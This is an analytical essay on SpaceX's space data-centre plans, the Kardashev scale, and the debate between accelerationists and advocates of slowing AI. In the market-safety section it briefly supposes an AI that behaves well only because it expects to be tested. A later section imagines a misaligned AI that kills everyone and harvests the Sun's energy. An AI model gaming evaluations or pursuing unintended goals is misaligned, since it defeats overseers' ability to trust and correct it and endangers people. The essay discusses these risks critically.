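Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has adopted the Kardashev scale as a business aim. On February 2, 2026, it acquired xAI, the AI company Musk had founded in 2023. In a memo about the deal, Musk proposed a million satellites to serve as orbiting data centers and called them "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The satellites would run on sunlight and send back the results of their computing, which would avoid heating the Earth.

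SpaceX repeated the aim in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The company predicts a spacefaring civilization that keeps expanding, "ultimately propelling us to Kardashev Type II status". A more immediate reason for going to space, according to SpaceX, is that demand for computing is growing faster than the supply of electricity. American electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023, and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. The company says a solar array in space can produce more than five times the energy of one the same size on the ground.

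According to the memo, as reported in Telecompetitor's *SpaceX Acquires xAI as Musk Eyes Space-Based Data Centers*, each ton of satellite would provide 100 kilowatts of computing, so launching a million tons a year would add 100 gigawatts annually, and Musk sees a path to launching a terawatt a year. Phillips (2026), in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents*, describes a later stage in which factories on the Moon would help build a constellation on the scale of a petawatt, or a thousand terawatts. The first model, AI1, would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average, according to SpaceX's *Starmind*.

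| Plan | Power | Added to today's K of 0.73 | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of launches at the memo's first rate | 100 gigawatts | 0.0002 | 2.5 × 10^-16 |
| A million AI1 satellites | 120 gigawatts | 0.0003 | 3 × 10^-16 |
| One year of launches at the memo's higher rate | 1 terawatt | 0.002 | 2.5 × 10^-15 |
| The petawatt constellation | 1 petawatt | 0.17 | 2.5 × 10^-12 |

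A million AI1 satellites would be an enormous addition to the world's computing, but only about one part in three quadrillion of the way to Type II. If SpaceX added power at a constant rate of one terawatt a year, it would reach Sagan's Type I in 10,000 years and the output of the Sun in 400 trillion years.

### Launches, cooling and commercial doubts

Even the first step is far beyond what anyone has done. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had put about 7,400 metric tons into orbit in total. The memo's first rate, a million tons a year, is about 135 times that amount annually. Starship, the company's new rocket, is supposed to carry 100 tons, so this would take 10,000 flights a year, more than one an hour. AI1 provides 70 kilowatts per ton rather than the 100 the memo assumed, so producing the same power would take about 14,000 flights. When SpaceX filed the prospectus, Starship had made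 12 test flights and had yet to deliver a payload to orbit.

Cooling has attracted the most skepticism. nanoscale views' *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026) points out that a vacuum is an excellent insulator, even though space is cold. A satellite has to radiate its heat, while data centers on the ground can pass theirs to air and water. SpaceX presents radiating heat as an advantage, because radiators need no chillers or cooling towers.

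Simple physics suggests that cooling is possible. A surface at 60 °C radiates about 700 watts per square meter, so a perfect two-sided radiator of under 90 square meters could shed AI1's average of 120 kilowatts. The solar panels would need about four times that area. This estimate leaves out the heat the radiator absorbs from the Sun and the Earth, the pumps and pipes that bring heat to it, and the mass of the whole system. Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory objects to business plans that rest on such quick estimates. Tomaswick (2026) reports in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* that Turyshev finds that physical constraints prevent companies from using most of what orbit seems to offer, and that the technology to overcome them is a long way off.

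In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) list other problems besides cooling: chip failures, radiation, limited bandwidth, crowded orbits and immature supply chains. They also stress that the speed of any expansion depends on Starship. In January 2026 Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away. A few months later, SpaceX's confidential draft prospectus warned that the data centers "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to fail. The talk of Type II should be read with similar caution, because it appears in a document meant to sell shares.

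On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission authorized SpaceX to deploy up to a million of the satellites, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). SpaceX must begin deployment by November 2033 and deploy a tenth of them by 2035 and half by November 2038. Half a million AI1 satellites would use 60 gigawatts, about 0.3% of the world's present energy supply. SpaceX aims to start mass production "as soon as late 2027".

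Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that at this scale even a small failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed, that would be 10,000, nearly as many as SpaceX has in orbit today. He also argued that a decision with global consequences should not rest on one country's licensing system.

### Musk and e/acc

Like e/acc, Musk wants civilization to climb the Kardashev scale. He sees AI as a reason to do it now and expects most of the climb to happen in space. But he doesn't speak for the movement, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, the kind of proposal e/acc exists to oppose. The prospectus justifies expansion by the prosperity it would bring and by the danger of keeping humanity on one planet.

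Musk also disagrees with e/acc's founders about where the energy will come from. They put nuclear fission first, at least in the short term. The energy writer Robert Bryce quotes Musk as saying in 2024 that anyone who understands the Kardashev scale will find it "utterly obvious" that nearly all energy generation will be solar. Musk is clearly right about the upper part of the scale, because the Sun already produces the power that defines Type II and a civilization only has to collect it. The scale doesn't settle the choice between solar and nuclear power on Earth for the next few decades.

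### How fast a Dyson swarm could grow

To use a star's whole energy output, a civilization would need a Dyson sphere, which in practice means a vast swarm of separate collectors orbiting the star. Rockets could never lift enough material from Earth, so factories in space would have to build both the collectors and more factories, with production doubling repeatedly.

Today's energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the output of the Sun. At 1% growth a year, each doubling takes 70 years, so 44 doublings take the 3,100 years shown in the table above. If machines in space could double their numbers every year, the same increase would take 44 years.

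Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked through a design of this sort in "Eternity in Six Hours" (2013). Automated machines would mine the planet Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors, which would power more mining. They estimated that the machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years, even if each batch of material took five years to turn into working collectors. Most of the work would happen in the last few years.

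Estimates like this are the best reason to think that advanced AI could help civilization reach Type II in decades instead of millennia, since a human workforce could not grow that quickly or live on Mercury. They show what is physically possible if the machines work. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, and the length of each doubling depends on how long such a factory would take to copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed the necessary automation and calculated what would follow, so their 31 years is not a forecast of when AI will make that automation possible.

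A complete swarm would also darken the Earth unless its builders left a gap. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so they would lose almost no energy by leaving one.

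## AI as the means, and the case against slowing it

At today's growth rates, humanity is more than a thousand years from using the Sun's whole output. The e/acc founders want to get there sooner with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they call history's greatest "force multiplier", something that lets the same people achieve far more. Building power plants takes engineers, and a human engineer takes over twenty years to raise and train. A company with one good AI engineer could have a million as soon as it had the chips and electricity to run them. Those engineers could then design more power plants and chip factories, which would supply the electricity and chips for more AI engineers.

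If this loop raised growth in energy use to 10% a year, civilization would reach Sagan's Type I in about 65 years and use as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 320. At 1% growth, reaching Type I would take about 620 years. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon predicted a similar pattern, "one big exponential" in which success attracts more people and money, but he doubted that growth would ever shoot up towards infinity.

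Most people who want to slow AI agree that it could be this powerful, which is why they worry about it. When Fridman asked about a middle ground between building it at full speed and never building it, Verdon replied that the market would make developers cautious. But most proposals to slow AI would only delay it, and the delay has to be weighed against its benefits.

### The cost of delay

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" states that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls preventing AI that would have saved people "a form of murder". The first claim is probably true. If AI cures a disease in 2035 instead of 2030, people will die of it in between. Testing a new drug also delays treatment that could save lives, but we still test drugs because an untested one might kill more people than it saves.

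In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated a far larger loss from delay. He estimated that our supercluster has 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people, so every second of delay in settling it loses over ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second. Despite these figures, Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, because a civilization that destroys itself loses all of those lives.

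Let V be the value of the future we could reach, p the chance that we survive to reach it, and d the fraction of it that a year's delay loses. Suppose the delay raises the chance of survival by Δp. Waiting is better if

(p + Δp)(1 − d)V > pV

which simplifies to Δp > pd/(1 − d). Since p is at most 1 and d is tiny, a year's delay is worth it whenever it raises the chance of survival by more than about d.

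In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the yearly loss at "about one part in five billion", and a rough calculation supports him. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a probe leaving now at almost the speed of light could only reach galaxies that are within about 16.5 billion light-years today. Leaving a year later would shorten its range by about one light-year, measured in today's distances. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so the loss is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* gets a similar figure from the age of the universe. Cosmic processes have been running for about ten billion years, so they are unlikely to destroy much more than a ten-billionth of the universe's value in any one year.

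| Estimate | Loss from a year's delay | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point more chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One part in a billion (implied) | Over 10 million years |
| Ord | One part in 5 billion | About 50 million years |
| EA Forum | One part in 10 billion | About 100 million years |

V can stand for energy as well as lives, so the inequality also applies to someone whose only aim is to climb the Kardashev scale. On Ord's figure, a ten-year pause would be worth the delay if it raised the chance of survival by one in 500 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so in practice the case for a given pause depends on whether it would make survival more or less likely. A bad pause could make it less likely, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead.

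### People who are alive now

The argument above gives no special weight to people who already exist, many of whom won't survive a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

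His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. That number depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

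The 97% also comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. The best wait is short if safety improves very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. For many settings he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

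In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom is more guarded than this reading suggests. In a note introducing the paper online, he says that deciding which timeline is best overall would require considering important factors he left out.

Verdon could use this argument, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of his case. He told Fridman that we owe the "greater grander future" to the people who could live in it. If those people count, the 2003 argument applies and safety matters far more than speed. If only living people count, there is a good case for haste, but people have little reason to care about a Type II civilization unless they expect to live to see it.

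### Fisher's theorem

Another e/acc argument is that regulation makes civilization less adaptable. The *Notes* base this on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, under which, as they state it, average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. They argue that regulation suppresses variance and so slows progress.

The theorem, which the biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930, is narrower than that. In its modern reading, natural selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variation due to the average effects of individual genes. This covers only the change that selection causes directly. Harmful mutations or a worsening environment can lower fitness at the same time, so a population with plenty of variance can still be dying out.

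The arithmetic does apply to companies. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms growing at 1% a year and half from firms growing at 3%. Average growth is 2%, and the variance is 0.01², or 0.0001. As the faster firms gain market share, average growth rises by 0.0001 a year, or 0.01 percentage points, which equals the variance. If the rates were 0% and 4%, average growth would rise four times as fast.

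But "fitness" here just means growth, so a company that grows by selling something addictive counts as fit. The calculation also assumes that fast growers stay fast and, more importantly, that somebody survives every failure. When one of a hundred reactor designs fails, engineers can learn from it and use the other ninety-nine, but nobody could do that after one of a hundred AI systems killed everyone.

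Variation over time works differently from variation between competitors. If a population doubles in good years and falls to a fifth of its size in bad ones, and each is equally likely, it grows by an average of 10% a year. But one good year and one bad year leave it at 40% of its starting size, and it can't recover from a year that reduces it to zero.

The *Notes* make a better argument against regulation, one that doesn't depend on Fisher. Regulators are trying to steer a system too complicated for their poor information and simple models. This is a real problem for detailed rules about how to build AI, but less of one for a rule that limits only the few most powerful systems and leaves everyone else free to experiment.

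### Who would control AI

Verdon also suspects that talk of safety helps powerful people gain more power. He told Fridman that large AI companies might use fear of doom to get regulations that shut out competitors, and that a "government backed AI cartel" could end up with absolute power over the public. He wants "separation of AI and state". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (December 2024) has a headline about whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American right to bear arms. His 2026 interview with Hsu has a chapter on the same theme, titled "Doomers Power Centralization".

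This is e/acc's best argument against slowing AI. History has many examples of people abusing unchecked power, and a licensing system for AI would give someone the power to refuse licenses. Verdon calls concentrated control of AI one of the biggest existential risks. If slowing AI made permanent tyranny more likely, the inequality above would count against slowing it.

Speed can also concentrate power, as Fridman pointed out to Verdon, because one company might get so far ahead that nobody catches up. Verdon's answer is competition and open-source AI that stays close behind the leaders. That helps only if people who have powerful AI can defend themselves against others who have it. If attacking is much easier than defending, giving everyone powerful AI lets any one person cause a disaster.

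Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed an alternative called d/acc in response to this problem, where the "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralized", among other words. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) wants to speed up technology that protects people more than it helps anyone hurt them, and technology that spreads power. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add context to misleading posts. He shares Verdon's fear of a small elite deciding for everyone, but he also thinks that superintelligent AI could cause disaster or permanently take control away from humanity if people build it the wrong way.

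Buterin has also described a way to slow AI without giving anyone a monopoly, though it would be hard to build and to get countries to accept. If liability rules proved too weak, the chips used for large-scale AI could require regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, so no government could stop its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

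Verdon and Buterin debated in spring 2026 in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, an episode of the a16z crypto show, which Andreessen's firm produces. The show's notes describe e/acc as pushing progress as quickly as possible and d/acc as accelerating "more carefully" to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. The firm aired the debate again in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both men want open, widely available AI, so someone who supports e/acc mainly out of fear of centralized power could switch to d/acc and give up very little.

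### Would the market make AI safe?

The e/acc case is much stronger if dangerous AI is unlikely. One argument that it is unlikely is that an AI can't learn everything about the world by thinking. It has to collect data and run experiments, which take time and energy, so it can't suddenly overtake everyone else. Verdon similarly told Fridman that a single huge intelligence would struggle to take in enough information to control everything.

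The physical minimum is tiny, though. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so erasing a million billion bits could in principle take three millionths of a joule. Laboratories and factories need far more resources, which might well slow an AI down but wouldn't make it safe. An AI would not need to know everything to be dangerous, and it could start from everything humans have already written down.

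Verdon relies more on markets. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so companies keep the systems people find useful and drop the rest. He compares this to breeding wolves into dogs. He thinks whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, and he expects outside auditors to appear because buyers will want proof of reliability.

This will work for many ordinary failures. A company whose AI keeps deleting customers' files will lose customers. But buyers can select only for behavior they can see, so an AI that behaves well because it expects to be tested will sell as well as a safe one. Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and a large enough disaster would leave no one alive to bring a claim.

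A good safety record so far wouldn't settle the question either. AI may have caused no catastrophe only because it isn't yet capable of one, and acceleration would remove that limit.

Verdon declines to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone. He told Fridman that society is too chaotic for anyone to calculate it, and that people naturally imagine frightening futures more readily than good ones. He may be right on both counts, but the inequality makes even a tiny change in the risk matter, and someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk cannot claim that it is small. He also cannot be confident that the same chaotic system will reward good AI.

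### A Type II civilization with nobody in it

Even without a disaster, machines might gradually replace people. The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence matters whether it runs on cells or chips. They say consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars. They compare loyalty to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the center of the universe. They also point out that we wouldn't exist if our ancestors had been able to stop other species from replacing them.

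That last argument is less comforting than it sounds, because our being glad that evolution produced us doesn't mean our ancestors should have been glad too. A parent can be happy for her children to outlive her and still not want a stranger to take her house.

Suppose that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals nobody intended, kills everyone and then surrounds the Sun with collectors. It uses 4 × 10^26 watts, which gives a K of 2.06, and goes on to other stars. Nothing in this civilization is conscious, so it has no joy or curiosity. Almost everyone would call this a catastrophe, even though it is a great success by the Kardashev scale and follows the "will of the universe" as well as anything could.

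Verdon replies in the *Notes* that unconscious "zombie" intelligence would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" and would lose to conscious minds. On this view, intelligence naturally becomes conscious with enough scale. Verdon offers no experiment or calculation to support this. The best evidence for it is that evolution gave us consciousness, presumably because it was useful. But machines may not need the traits that evolution produced. Airplanes fly faster than birds without flapping their wings, and chess programs beat every human player, though hardly anyone thinks they experience the game. Even if conscious machines did win, they might be miserable, since being good at collecting energy doesn't require enjoying it.

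Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on AI risk who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, commented in 2023 that he and Verdon didn't seem to disagree about which actions would lead to which outcomes. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. On their reading, both men expect the same future but disagree about whether it is terrible, as Yudkowsky thinks, or good, as Verdon does. Mowshowitz added that most e/acc supporters don't share Verdon's view, and put the share who do at "perhaps roughly 15%" of those willing to use the label on Twitter. He attributed the number to surveys but didn't give their size or wording, so it is a rough guess about a self-selected group. It does suggest that most people who called themselves e/acc wanted humanity to survive.

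Verdon's defenders reply that he plainly values consciousness. He spoke to Fridman of its "preciousness" and said that in the most likely future people will augment themselves with AI and live alongside other kinds of machine intelligence. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz's account of Verdon's later debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, notes that Verdon briefly admitted that free energy and growth are not the only things he values for their own sake.

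If so, much of the dispute is about facts. Yudkowsky and Verdon could both want a universe full of conscious minds and disagree about whether unguided competition would produce one. But then Verdon should be willing to give up some growth to secure that outcome. If he would choose a smaller civilization with people in it over a larger one without them, energy isn't the goal. A rule that protected consciousness but reduced energy use could then be good by his own standards.

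### Shared ideals and shared interests

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks e/acc and effective altruism have more in common than either admits. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it has funded much of the work on AI risk. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres writes that the two would seem to hold the same position when viewed more broadly, and that they differ most over how risky AGI is.

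Torres is right about the shared ideal. Bostrom's trillions of future lives would fit easily into an e/acc manifesto. But people who share that ideal can still disagree seriously about whether the current path toward it will end in disaster. Many others who want to slow AI have no interest in settling galaxies and just want their children to live to adulthood.

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism both make what Silicon Valley already wanted to do look principled. She notes that effective altruists who ask for slower development still push for developing AI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, applies a similar criticism to SpaceX, whose pitch to investors relies heavily on the idea that AGI is close. The reasoning is that if AGI will solve humanity's problems,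 building it fast is both a moral duty and "the investment opportunity of a lifetime".

AI may turn out to be as powerful as its sellers promise, even if their claims are sales pitches. White's criticism fits companies that warn about AI while racing to build it, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky well. He and Nate Soares want governments worldwide to ban advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it, and it is hard to think of a policy that would cost the industry more.
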